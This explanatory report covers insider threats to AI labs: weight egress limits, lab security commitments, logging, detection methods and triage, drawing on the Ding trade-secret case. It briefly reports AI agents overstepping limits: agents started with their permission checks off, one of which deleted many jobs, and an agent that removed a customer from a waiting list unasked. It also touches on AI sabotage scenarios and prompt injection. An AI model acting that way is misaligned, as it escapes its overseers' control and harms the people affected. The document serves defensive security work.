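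| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| 2,000 pages of documents | 200 megabytes | 1.6 seconds | 2 minutes 40 seconds |

At the faster speed, copying the weights takes about two and a quarter hours. At the slower speed, if the security team stops the transfer after a full day, only 108 gigabytes have left, about a tenth of the model.

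A lab can also calculate the cap from the delay it wants. A cap of about 3 megabits per second would make the weights take 30 days to transfer out. Making the documents take even one day would require a cap of about 19 kilobits per second, which is slower than a home modem of the late 1990s. Nobody could work over such a connection, so egress limits can help protect weights but not documents or ideas.

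These figures are illustrative. Weights stored at two bytes per parameter take twice as long to move, while a compressed version at half a byte takes half as long and may still work well. A careful lab would therefore base its limit on the smallest copy worth stealing. It would also apply the limit to the total data leaving the environment, and account for every environment that holds a copy.

The bandwidth limit must also leave room for legitimate traffic. Ten megabits per second can carry about 200 text answers of 1,000 words each every second. Images and video need much more, and so do researchers who move training data between data centres.

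Anthropic called its egress limits "preliminary" in 2025 and did not give a figure. It expected them to become low enough, over time, that stealing weights unnoticed would be very difficult even for an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems. The company also said that setting the limits helped the people who detect and respond to attacks, because its engineers had to find out what data was leaving and why. This knowledge may have been as useful as the early limits, since a security team has to know which transfers are normal to spot unusual ones.

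### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published

Anthropic has published more detail about access to model weights than most of its competitors. Its ASL-3 measures included more than 100 new controls, and its February 2026 risk report highlights ten. Anthropic chose them with many kinds of attacker in mind, and some do not restrain an employee who already has legitimate access.

| Control | What it does | Effect on an employee with access |
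|---|---|---|
| Egress limits | Slow down data leaving sensitive environments | Strong for weights, weak for documents |
| Second employee's approval | Stops one person from opening the weights alone | Strong if the approver checks |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Block copies of weights to storage outside the company's perimeter | Strong for that route |
| Network segmentation | Separates more and less sensitive systems | Strong for staff outside the most sensitive area |
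| Central monitoring | Collects logs and flags unusual activity | Helps catch the person, may not prevent the copy |
| Approved software only | Blocks all other programs on staff devices | Moderate |
| Device authorisation | Keeps personal devices off systems with weights | Moderate |
| Network location rules | Reject sensitive operations from unapproved places | Moderate |
| Hardware security keys | Defeat fake login pages | Little, as the employee holds the key |
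| Hourly logins | Shorten the life of a stolen session | Little |

The first two columns summarise Anthropic's descriptions, and the third is a judgement based on how each control works. That judgement is rough because Anthropic withholds details that would help an attacker. According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 risk report lists the same ten controls but redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Outside readers can't tell whether those caveats are minor technicalities or large gaps.

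Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, has published security targets but no list of controls. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework recommend RAND's security level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological or chemical weapons, level 3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. Level 2 does not cover insiders, so the target for weapons-related models requires little protection against a dishonest employee. DeepMind reasoned that most of the weapons risk comes from people with few resources, who would struggle to steal weights. The framework presents the levels as recommendations for the whole industry, so they are poor evidence of what DeepMind has built.

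### Which insiders Anthropic's commitments cover

Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promises strong protection against most attackers who try to steal model weights, but not against the employees best placed to steal them. Until May 2025, it excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That month, Anthropic activated the standard and extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and to anyone whom a state has compromised.

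Anthropic calls insiders "sophisticated" if they have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, and "basic" otherwise. An expert hacker in the finance department is therefore basic, and a researcher who can request access is sophisticated even if they know nothing about security. Anthropic still requires that researcher to get a second person's approval, but does not promise that its controls would stop them.

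The policy's changelog explains the decision by the harms ASL-3 is meant to prevent. In the weapons scenarios, many people use a model without safeguards, which Anthropic thinks is more likely to happen through jailbreaks (requests phrased to defeat the safeguards) than through theft. The few employees capable of stealing a model would not change that risk much. In the other scenarios, AI systems sabotage research from inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

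This argument about probabilities is reasonable, but it doesn't account for what a thief might do with the weights. If one employee published them, anyone could get a copy without safeguards, and Anthropic could not fix that the way it can fix a jailbreak. The argument also doesn't cover theft for a competitor or a foreign government, which would need only one copy.

People also disagree about who counts as an insider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run data centres that hold Anthropic's models, and they also compete with Anthropic. In an online debate about the policy, one critic pointed out that Anthropic had promised to withstand "corporate espionage teams". The critic argued that if a senior executive at a cloud company ordered such a team to take the weights from the company's own servers, Anthropic could not stop it and would have broken its promise. The critic thought such a theft unlikely,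 but objected to Anthropic making a commitment it could not keep.

A defender of the policy replied that people at partner companies with authorised access are also insiders under CISA's broad definition, which would mean the exclusion already covers them. The critic answered that almost nobody outside Anthropic would read "insider" that way, and this reading might enlarge the excluded group from 50–100 people to 2,000–3,000. The defender did not accept that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights, but agreed to argue for clearer wording in the next version.

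Security specialists routinely count contractors and suppliers as insiders, so the defender has the better case on what the word means. But the critic is more convincing about the policy, because the policy's list of attackers in scope refers to "internal employees", and a reader would naturally take the footnote about insiders to mean the same people. Even the broad definition may not cover an executive who orders a theft, since the executive may have no authorised access to the weights.

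Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the detailed lists of required controls, which it had found too rigid. The risk report from that month still excludes sophisticated insiders, and defines them by their access without specifying their employer. The August report also excludes them, and according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic admits that neither it nor any other leading developer can yet withstand them.

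For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make sure even malicious staff with the highest level of access can't use them to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require internal controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic presents this as an ambition for the industry and declines to promise it alone. For now, to guard against employees with this much access, a lab has to rely on vetting, colleagues who notice something wrong, and investigators.

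### The cost to research, and how exceptions accumulate

These controls mostly slow down honest researchers. If 200 researchers each need approval three times a day and wait ten minutes each time, the lab loses 100 working hours daily. If they need approval only for rare actions, perhaps five times a week across the whole lab, it loses less than an hour a week. The design of the work therefore matters more than the strictness of the rule, and tools that never expose the weights can let researchers work without needing approval.

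Compartments can also lead teams to repeat each other's work, which is harder to measure because the teams may never find out. A researcher may spend a month on a method that another team has already tried and abandoned.

There is little public evidence on the size of the loss. Anthropic says that its extra checks on code changes did not significantly slow its engineers, partly because Claude helps review routine changes, but the company has an interest in saying so and gives no measurements. The prototype environments should produce better evidence, but Anthropic's October update does not include results. Anthropic had already acknowledged in a July 2023 post, *Frontier Model Security*, that it is tempting to neglect security when all is going well and security seems to be in tension with other goals.

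Under that pressure, labs grant exemptions that everyone expects to be temporary, such as when a control blocks a legitimate task close to a deadline. Each exemption may be sensible, but the people who asked for it have no reason to ask for its removal, and new systems may come to depend on it. After a few years, a lab with a strict policy can have a long list of people and programs that are exempt from it.

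The August 2026 report, as ai.rud.is describes it, includes an incident that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting switched off the filters that block dangerous biological content for all traffic from the companies that supply human feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people worked on those platforms. The setting also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged, so nothing drew attention to the gap. The filters control what people can get out of a model rather than who can copy it, but an access control could fail in the same way.

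The other incident involved an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself. An employee gave it an open-ended job on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start more agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but can't confirm it, because neither the employee's AI use nor the agents' activity was recorded. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks.

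Agents complicate least privilege because an agent that works with an employee's account can reach everything the employee can, at any hour and much faster. A lab that has cut a folder's readers to 20 people may also have let in several hundred agents. The simplest remedy is to give each agent its own account, with access only to what its task needs.

Exceptions need similar treatment. Each should have an owner, a written reason and a date when it expires unless renewed, and the security team should watch whether the number of exceptions is rising. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" first among its next steps, which suggests that it had a fair number. Investigators also need the list of exceptions, because an employee who is exempt from a control can do things that would trigger an alert if anyone else did them.

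## Recording activity and detecting data that leaves

Even a lab with strict access rules has some people who can copy valuable files. To find out whether they did, the lab relies mostly on records its systems made at the time. Most systems keep logs to help engineers fix faults, so the entries seldom show directly what an investigator needs to know. Insider risk staff have to pick out the useful logs, identify the person behind each entry, and look for signs that data has left the lab.

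### What the systems record

Gardner and colleagues list 25 technical sources that a programme can draw on and 15 others, from printer logs to company credit card records. They doubt that every company collects them all, and advise starting with whichever sources would show damage to the most critical assets. For an AI lab worried about stolen files, these eight come first:

| Record | What an entry shows | What it leaves open |
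|---|---|---|
| Logins | Account, time, device and network address | Who was at the keyboard |
| File access | Which account opened or copied which document | Whether the job required it |
| Code repositories | Which account downloaded which code | What happened to the copy afterwards |
| Device activity | Programs run, USB drives connected, files copied | Anything done on a personal device |
| Network transfers | Destination and amount of data | Often the content, because of encryption |
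| Cloud services | Files shared or downloaded, changes to permissions | What an outside recipient did next |
| Badge readers | Which badge opened which door | Who was carrying the badge |
| Employment dates | Start, change of team, resignation, last day | What the person did in between |

Network monitoring software has less data to handle than software that collects logs from every laptop. But it misses a file that someone copies to a USB drive, because that copy never crosses the network. A lab therefore needs both kinds of software.

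Each entry also needs enough detail for an analyst to match it with others. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, has published an event logging baseline with CISA and other partners. According to a summary by the vendor Axoflow, *ASD's ACSC Best Practices for Event Logging and Threat Detection*, a useful entry gives the time to the millisecond, the user, the device, the session, the source and destination addresses, and the command the user ran.

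How long to keep logs depends partly on cost. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* describes an August 2026 guide for US civilian agencies, which have to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. If Google had deleted its logs after a year, it would have lost the record of Linwei Ding's first seven months of uploads. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google searched Ding's network history around the end of December 2023 and found uploads going back to May 2022, 19 months earlier.

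A lab can move older logs to cheaper, slower storage, but it should keep the originals. CISA warns against keeping the only lasting copy in the SIEM system, because such systems often process entries as they arrive and may discard details that an investigator later needs. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, a separate government guide, covers which logs to send to the SIEM system first.

The lab also has to protect the logs from its own administrators. Gardner and colleagues advise that system administrators should have no control over audits of their own work, and suggest that even a firm with a single administrator can give the logs to a manager or an outside reviewer. A larger lab can send a second copy of the logs to storage where nobody can alter it until a set date.

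### From an account to a person

One employee may have a login name, a separate username for code, a badge, a laptop, a phone and several cloud accounts. The lab keeps a directory that links each of these to a person and records when the link starts and ends. The dates matter because people hand back laptops and replace lost badges, and a network may give the same internal address to several machines in one day.

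Suppose a network log shows that an internal address sent 600 megabytes to a file-sharing site at 14:03. A program looks up which laptop had that address at that time, and the equipment list identifies its owner. The login log shows the owner's account was active on the laptop. The badge log shows the owner entered the building that morning, and the personnel file shows they resigned on Monday. None of these entries would attract attention on its own.

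The chain breaks easily if the clocks are out of sync. If the network log's clock ran three minutes slow, the log would record the same upload at 14:00. If another engineer's laptop had used the address until 14:01, the program would name the wrong engineer. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that US agencies must now synchronise timestamps as part of their minimum logging requirements.

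Combining records can also reveal a pattern that separate teams would miss. In one of CERT's cases, an employee switched off the antivirus software, installed malware, used it to get into a supervisor's computer and planted destructive code on a critical server. The employer considered each event too minor to examine. Gardner and colleagues think a SIEM system that linked the events would have raised a high-priority alert.

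Even a perfect chain of records leads only to an account and a device. Gardner and colleagues warn that an intruder may use coworkers' accounts to divert suspicion or frame someone, so an investigator needs separate evidence, such as camera footage, of who was using the account and device.

### Employees and their AI agents

Theft is harder to detect when an AI agent uses an engineer's credentials, because the logs record the agent's actions under the engineer's name. If a log entry shows that the engineer's account opened 4,000 files at 3 a.m., the engineer may have copied them or told an agent to, and either could be theft. But an agent might also have misunderstood an ordinary request or followed instructions that an outsider had hidden in a web page, in which case the engineer may not know that anything happened.

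Agents sometimes take steps that nobody requested. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a case in August in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user what they wanted. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it. If an agent did something similar with a lab's files and the log showed only the user's name, an investigator would first suspect the user.

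The remedy begins with the separate account for each agent recommended earlier. Each log entry should then identify the agent, the person or agent that started it, and the task. There can be several agents between a person and an action because, as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) explains, some agents create sub-agents to do part of the work. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes a proposed project with the same aim, in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would look at ways to trace an action to the agent that took it and then to the person who delegated the authority. The proposal, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), was still a draft in February.

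TechInformed reports that, under the Australian guidance, operators should record prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions, and any change to an agent's identity or privileges. The prompts and tool calls are probably the most useful to an investigator. Prompts show what the person asked for. A tool call is the model's request to do something, such as read a file or send a message, so it shows what data moved. The model's written reasoning is weaker evidence because it may leave out what influenced the result.

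These logs are also large. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* recommends sending logs of agents' conversations and plugin use to a SIEM system, keeping them ready for analysis for 90 to 180 days, and storing them longer where an investigation might need them.

Giving AI agents separate identities from the staff who run them improves detection as well as fairness. An engineer might open 50 files a day and run an agent that opens 5,000. If the lab counts them together, the engineer could copy 500 files by hand and raise the daily total by only about 10%. If the lab counts the engineer's activity separately, the same copying would raise it to eleven times its usual level.

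### Google's monitoring, as prosecutors describe it

The most detailed public description of such a system at an AI company comes from the case of former Google engineer Linwei Ding. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that a jury convicted him in January 2026, and that the judge threw out the espionage counts but let seven counts of stealing trade secrets stand. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

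The US Department of Justice's indictment describes several layers of security at Google. The company put guards on its campus and cameras on most building entrances, and required staff to scan a badge at the front door. It restricted some floors to staff with certain badges. Each device on the network had to identify itself, and every employee needed a password and a second proof of identity to log in to a work account. Google logged employees' activity, including file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, and limited access to the trade secrets in the case to people whose jobs related to them.

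Its DLP system "monitored and logged certain data transfers" to and from the network. That description does not specify which transfers the system covered, and prosecutors do not mention blocking. A system that only logs transfers does not stop files from leaving, but its records can still support an investigation months later.

Google also collected badge times and locations, login IP addresses, and two-factor authentication logs in one database, which automated tools and human analysts checked regularly. If someone used an employee's account from an IP address registered in one place while the employee's badge opened a door in another, the system generated an "Impossible Location Signal" and notified the security team.

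The signal can work even when no file looks suspicious and the amount of data is normal. It needs both records, so it can't be used when an employee works from home and scans no badge. Internet addresses can also be misleading, because a company's own remote-access service may make a worker in London appear to be in California. An analyst therefore has to check what caused the conflict.

A badge record shows only where the badge was, not who scanned it. Google later watched camera footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days in December 2023 when Ding was in China. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports the allegation that Ding had asked a former intern to do it. The scans could fool a manager who looked only at attendance, but they might have exposed him in the joined database, because the signal compares records such as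 a badge scan in California and a login from China. Prosecutors do not say whether this happened, or which record led Google to notice an upload that Ding made from China that month.

Google told employees to report remote work abroad and automatically limited network access for those travelling to certain countries, including China, North Korea and Iran. Automatic limits are useful because they apply before anyone has done anything suspicious. But Ding still uploaded files from Google's network while in China. Either the limits did not cover those files, Google did not know he was there, or the controls failed in some other way.

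Prosecutors had a reason to make the system sound thorough, since they had to show that Google took reasonable steps to protect its trade secrets. This part of the indictment is good evidence of what Google had built, but it gives no figures for alerts raised or transfers missed.

### Fixed rules

The Impossible Location Signal is a fixed rule, which raises an alert or blocks an action whenever an event meets a condition someone wrote in advance. A lab might write another to block any USB drive on a machine that can read model weights. Fixed rules work from the first day because they need no history of the person's behaviour, and an analyst can see at once why one fired. They work best for actions that hardly anyone has a good reason to take.

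Rules about quantity are harder to set. CrowdStrike's *Exposing Insider Threats through Data Protection, Identity, and HR Context*, a security company's account of its own product, includes a rule that flags anyone who sends out more than 1% of the data leaving a company. The average person in a firm of 50 accounts for 2%, so the rule would raise alerts constantly there, while in a lab of 3,000 it would flag only people who sent more than 30 times the average.

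Even there, the rule would miss documents. If the lab sends out 10 terabytes in the period the rule covers, the threshold is 100 gigabytes. The 2,000 pages of research in the earlier example come to 200 megabytes, or 0.002% of the total. CrowdStrike tells customers to adjust the threshold, but one low enough to catch those pages would flag almost everyone who sends a video.

A rule also protects only the machines that enforce it. In one of CERT's cases, a financial institution banned USB drives and disabled them on nearly every computer. A senior analyst found the one computer that still accepted them, used it to copy 20,000 mortgage applicants' records every Sunday, and sold more than two million records over two years. Regularly checking for machines that had stopped enforcing the ban might have cost the institution little.

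### Matching the content of a file

Data loss prevention (DLP) software can check a file's size and destination, and can also compare its contents with what the lab wants to protect. Comparing contents works best on the laptop, because browsers encrypt most traffic before it reaches the network. Unless the company decrypts outgoing traffic, DLP software elsewhere on the network may detect only where the data went and how much was sent.

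The simplest comparison uses an exact hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files practically never do. The lab can store the hashes of its secret documents and check the hash of every outgoing file against the list. But changing even one comma in a document gives it an unrelated hash, so this method misses the next draft.

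Software can use a partial fingerprint to recognise a piece of a document. It splits the text into short overlapping runs of words, hashes each run and stores some or all of the hashes. With runs of eight words, a 1,000-word document has 993 runs, the last starting at word 993. If an employee pastes 200 consecutive words of it into an email, the email contains 193 of those runs. Changing one word in the middle breaks only eight of them, so 185 still match.

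This catches excerpts and lightly edited copies, but not paraphrases. It can also confuse documents that share ordinary text, such as the copyright notice at the top of every code file, so the lab has to remove common passages from its list.

A classifier can flag a research note that someone wrote an hour ago, because it doesn't need the original document for comparison. Engineers give it examples of sensitive and ordinary files, and it learns to estimate how likely a new file is to be sensitive. At an AI lab, a secret note about training a model may look very much like a published paper on the same subject, so the classifier may stop researchers from sharing public work. It may also let through a short table of secret settings that has no distinctive features.

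Many companies also rely on labels such as "confidential", which software can read quickly. Detection can depend on information attached to a file, as the Ding case shows. Prosecutors say that Ding copied data from Google's source files into Apple Notes on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. As Eslinger (2026) reported in *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*, a Google security manager testified that the cutting and pasting removed information identifying Google as the author.

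An exact hash would not have matched the new PDFs either. A partial fingerprint might have matched, since the words could have survived the conversion, but only if Google had fingerprinted the originals and its software could read the PDFs. A lab can also use the device's records to log when a program copies a large amount of text from a protected document and link that to the new file, so that it still treats the file as sensitive after the label is gone.

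### Scoring a person's behaviour

User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) software first collects a baseline, such as the number of files each person uploads a day. It then scores new activity by its distance from that baseline, often with a simple formula:

score = (today's count − usual average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the count normally varies. If an engineer usually uploads 2 files a day, with a standard deviation of 2, then 12 uploads give a score of 5, which is unusual enough to examine. Five uploads give a score of only 1.5, which could happen on any busy day.

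Comparing people with their own past activity is fairer to those with unusual jobs. Someone who has always sent 40 files a day to customers would score close to zero against their own past, but above 9 every day against a team that averages 3 uploads with a standard deviation of 4. The comparison doesn't work for people who have just joined, or for those who were already stealing data when the software started measuring their activity.

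After a few months, a download of 20,000 records on a Sunday would have been normal for the analyst who copied mortgage records, though presumably for nobody else in the department. The employer had noticed the weekend visits but took them for hard work. Comparing the analyst with peers would have been more useful than comparing them with their own past activity, but most programmes need both comparisons.

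Gardner and colleagues point out that a short baseline can make a temporary busy period look normal, while a long one is more likely to include misconduct. CrowdStrike lets customers choose baseline periods from seven days to more than 30. Its software also looks for events that are new for the person, such as a first upload to a particular website, and for destinations that are rarely used across the company.

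The software combines the results into a single score for each user, from 1 to 100, based on 25 indicators, including identity risk, the sensitivity of the data and whether the employee is about to leave. Combining weak signs helps an analyst decide whom to look at first. The score adds up points that the software assigns and the customer can adjust, so a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of theft. CrowdStrike demonstrates the product on attacks that its own staff simulated, which shows that the software can find the patterns it was built for.

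Behaviour scoring can flag kinds of theft that nobody thought to write a rule for, but rare behaviour is usually innocent, and much normal work is irregular. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) explains a technical version of this problem, which affects the many systems that learn to reproduce normal activity and flag whatever they reproduce badly. Company logs consist mostly of gaps with short bursts of activity, so when the software divides them into fixed periods, nearly every entry is zero. A system can then do well by predicting that nothing will happen. The paper proposes modelling whether a person was active separately from how much they did.

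Researchers have little real data to test such ideas on. *Chimera* (2025) notes that companies rarely release records of employee activity, for privacy and legal reasons. Most studies instead use artificial data that CERT created, as *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) does. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), one version covers 1,000 imaginary employees and about 32.8 million actions. Experts inserted 7,316 of those actions as abnormal, or about one in 4,500, and they belong to 70 employees. That is 7% of the staff, a share probably far higher than at a real lab, so good results on this data may not carry over to a real company.

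Language models may help investigators read logs. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) tests models on raw audit logs. The models must find every action that moves a user's files off the system, ignore temporary and system files, and judge how suspicious each action is. A model used this way could explain an odd sequence of events in plain language, which a numerical score can't do. In its August guide, CISA treats such output as derived data to be kept alongside the original log entries. It also calls for a person to review any decision with serious consequences, which is sensible when the decision may end someone's career.

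### Decoy files and marked copies

A decoy is a file that looks valuable but that nobody needs for their work, such as a document called "training recipe, final" in a folder of genuine research. The lab sets an alert for anyone who opens or copies it. The lab doesn't need a baseline of normal use to interpret the alert, which usually means that someone was browsing or copying the whole folder.

Decoys can't catch a researcher who takes only documents they already know. They also cause false alarms, for example when backup programs, search tools or AI agents read every file in a folder, so the lab has to recognise those accounts and exclude them. A convincing but false research result could waste a month of a colleague's time, so it is safer to fill a decoy with something plausible that nobody would act on.

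Marked copies help a lab trace a document after it has leaked. The lab gives each reader a slightly different version and records who received which. If the text has ten places where either of two equivalent phrases would work, the lab can make 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, distinct copies. When one turns up at a competitor, the combination of phrases identifies the original reader. Marks in the wording survive even if someone photographs the page.

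The marks help only if the lab obtains the stolen copy or a long enough quotation from it, which may never happen if a foreign company uses the document quietly. The marks show whose copy was taken, but that person may have left it on a desk or had their account hacked. Labs can use the same technique to look for the source of a press leak, which raises different questions about staff rights.

### Adding up small amounts

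A patient thief can avoid triggering a daily upload alert by taking a few files at a time. If the alert is set at 10 files a day, an engineer who normally uploads 2 can begin uploading 5 without ever triggering it. Prosecutors say that Ding uploaded more than 1,000 files over about 11 months, an average of roughly three a day, although the uploads were periodic and some days must have had many more.

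A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, catches a small change by remembering it. Each day the software adds the amount by which the person exceeded their usual level, after subtracting a small allowance for ordinary variation:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − 2 − 1)

Here x(t) is the number of files uploaded on day t, 2 is the engineer's daily average and 1 is the allowance. S(t−1) is the previous day's total. The "max" keeps the total from falling below zero, so a quiet month does not offset heavy uploads later. The alarm level in this example is 20.

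On a normal day the engineer uploads 2 files, which would change the total by 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, so it stays at zero. On the first day with 5 uploads the total rises to 2, on the second to 4, and on the tenth to 20, which sets off the alarm. Over those ten days the engineer has uploaded 50 files, 30 more than usual.

The delay depends on the size of the increase:

| Uploads a day | Added to the total each day | Alarm | Files uploaded by then |
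|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Never | – |
| 4 | 1 | Day 20 | 80 |
| 5 | 2 | Day 10 | 50 |
| 7 | 4 | Day 5 | 35 |
| 9 | 6 | Day 4 | 36 |

A threshold of 10 a day would miss all of these, while the cumulative sum misses only the smallest. The lab can cover that one with another check, such as one on file sensitivity.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives common settings for the method: an allowance of half a standard deviation and an alarm level of four standard deviations. With the standard deviation of 2 files used earlier, the allowance would again be 1, but the alarm level would be 8. The engineer would reach it on day 4, after 20 files. The lower alarm level would also cause more false alarms. Someone who uploads 7 files a day in the days before a conference would set off the lower alarm on the second day and the higher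 one on the fifth.

Statisticians describe this choice by the average run length, the mean number of observations before an alarm. A lab wants this number to be high when nothing has changed and low after a theft begins. *Change Point Models for Real-time Cyber Attack Detection in Connected Vehicle Environment* (2020) notes that the two settings control this number, and that basic versions of the method assume each observation is independent of the last. Uploads often break that assumption, because a deadline that makes Tuesday busy probably makes Wednesday busy too. False alarms may therefore be more frequent than the textbook formulas predict.

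The method also depends on a reliable estimate of the engineer's usual rate. If the software recalculates the average each day from the previous 30 days, every day of extra copying raises the engineer's "normal" rate by 0.1 files. The total then reaches 20 on day 16 instead of day 10, by which time the engineer has uploaded 80 files. The total never goes above 21, so an alarm level of 22 would miss the copying. A lab can avoid this by fixing the average for several months at a time, or by taking it from colleagues in similar jobs.

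### What monitoring cannot see

Gardner and colleagues warn that a person can photograph a screen with a phone and send the picture over a mobile network that the employer does not control. A video of scrolling source code could capture millions of lines. The company's logs may show that someone opened the files, but not that anyone filmed them.

In one of CERT's cases, two engineers from a tyre manufacturer visited a former client's factory on the pretext of inspecting equipment. One kept watch while the other photographed a secret machine with a phone and later emailed the pictures from a personal account to a work address. The factory's security staff could not see the record this left at the engineers' employer. The factory had locked doors and signs forbidding cameras, but nobody enforced these restrictions on the visitors.

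A lab can ban phones from a few sensitive rooms and put guards or metal detectors at the doors, but it can't do much to stop someone from photographing a screen at home. Insiders have told CERT that theft is easier at home because there are no colleagues who might walk past. A lab may decide that staff can read its most valuable documents only in the office.

Conversation leaves even less evidence. A researcher can describe an unreleased model to a friend over dinner, and a lab that recorded everything staff say at work would still miss it and would have trouble keeping its researchers. Colleagues sometimes hear about these conversations, or someone at a rival asks a question that reveals knowledge the rival should not have, but the lab finds out only if people are willing to report what they notice.

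Theft is hardest to detect when staff carry the information in memory. A researcher who has worked on a training method for a year can explain it to a new employer without reopening the document that describes it. At most, an investigator can use the logs to list who has read that document.

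## Separating thefts from false alarms

Most people flagged by detection software have done nothing wrong, because theft is so rare that even an accurate detector raises far more false alerts than true ones. Analysts therefore have to sort the alerts before anyone investigates a colleague.

### Why most alerts are false

The detection rate is the share of thefts that raise an alert, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that do. An analyst looking at a new alert needs a different figure, the precision, which is the share of alerts that are true. It depends partly on the base rate, or how common theft is among everything the software checks:

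precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

Suppose a lab checks 5,000 staff once a month, which makes 60,000 checks a year. Thefts take place in three of those staff-months, a base rate of 1 in 20,000, and the software detects 80% of them. All these inputs are invented. On average the lab gets 2.4 true alerts a year, and the number of false ones depends on the false positive rate:

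| False positive rate | True alerts a year | False alerts a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4 | About 600 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 2.4 | About 60 | 3.8% |
| 0.01% | 2.4 | About 6 | 29% |

Catching more thefts would barely raise precision, the share of alerts that are real thefts. At a 1% false positive rate, software that caught every theft would raise it only from 0.4% to 0.5%. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that looks for hackers in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems.

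More frequent checks make the problem worse. If the lab scored everyone daily with a 1% false positive rate, it would flag about 50 innocent people every working day. Software that scores single events has even more chances to be wrong, and analysts would soon ignore its alerts if too many were false. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that Google has used since 2018. By the paper's calculation, a company with 10 million events a day would get 10,000 false alerts a day at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

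No public source gives the base rate of data theft by staff at an AI lab. Surveys of insider incidents report large numbers. Kantchelian and colleagues cite one in which the share of companies with 20 to 41 incidents rose from 53% in 2018 to 67% in 2022. *RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) repeats an estimate that insiders account for nearly a third of cybercrime. These figures need caution because security vendors pay for many such surveys and gain from alarming results. An "incident" may be a misdirected email, and a company that buys more monitoring will find more incidents even if its staff behave as before. The insider share of cybercrime also can't serve as a base rate, because it leaves out the employees who stole nothing.

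The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact number of thefts. If the invented lab had 30 a year instead of three, precision at a 1% false positive rate would still be below 4%.

### Close, watch or open a case

A 20-hour inquiry into each of the 600 false alerts would keep about seven investigators busy all year. Triaging each alert for ten minutes would take 100 hours in total. Triage also spares innocent people an inquiry that colleagues may hear about.

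Kantchelian and colleagues explain that an analyst can make sense of someone opening a sensitive file only by knowing the person's role, team and projects. If the file belongs to a team they work with, the access is probably normal. If neither they nor their team has ever worked with its owners, it may deserve a closer look. An analyst can usually make five checks from existing records, without contacting the person:

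| Check | Reason to close the alert | Reason to open a case |
|---|---|---|
| Business reason | A ticket or written approval covers the transfer | No current project explains it |
| Sensitivity of the data | Public or routine material | Weights, training methods or customer data |
| Destination | A supplier the lab has approved | A personal account or a competitor |
| Role | The person works on the project | The person has no link to the project |
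| Second independent signal | Other records look normal | A badge scan conflicts with the login, for example |

An analyst has to weigh an employee's role together with what the employee did with the data. A researcher who works on a training method has a good reason to open the document that describes it, but not to send it to a personal account. For the most valuable data, analysts should therefore never close an alert just because the employee's role justifies access.

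A high score is weak evidence by itself. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) lists three innocent causes of a high score: an unusual day, a person unlike those in the software's training data, and a record whose contents are hard to predict. An analyst who closes an alert should write down why and keep the evidence, because some innocent explanations turn out to be false. Google, for example, closed its first inquiry into Linwei Ding too early.

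Watching suits an alert that is odd but not serious. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" for hacking alerts, as a middle course between acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring them all, which makes the system useless. For an employee, the analyst might wait two weeks to see whether a second alert follows. The watch needs an end date, or the lab will build up a list of people under permanent suspicion. Watching is the wrong choice when a large transfer is still running, since the lab may lose the whole file.

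### When a second signal helps

Suppose the invented lab adds a second check, which also flags 1% of innocent staff and flags half of the thefts that the first check detects. The lab now alerts an analyst only when both checks flag someone. If the two checks are independent for innocent staff, false alerts fall from 600 to 6. True alerts fall from 2.4 to 1.2, and precision rises from 0.4% to 17%.

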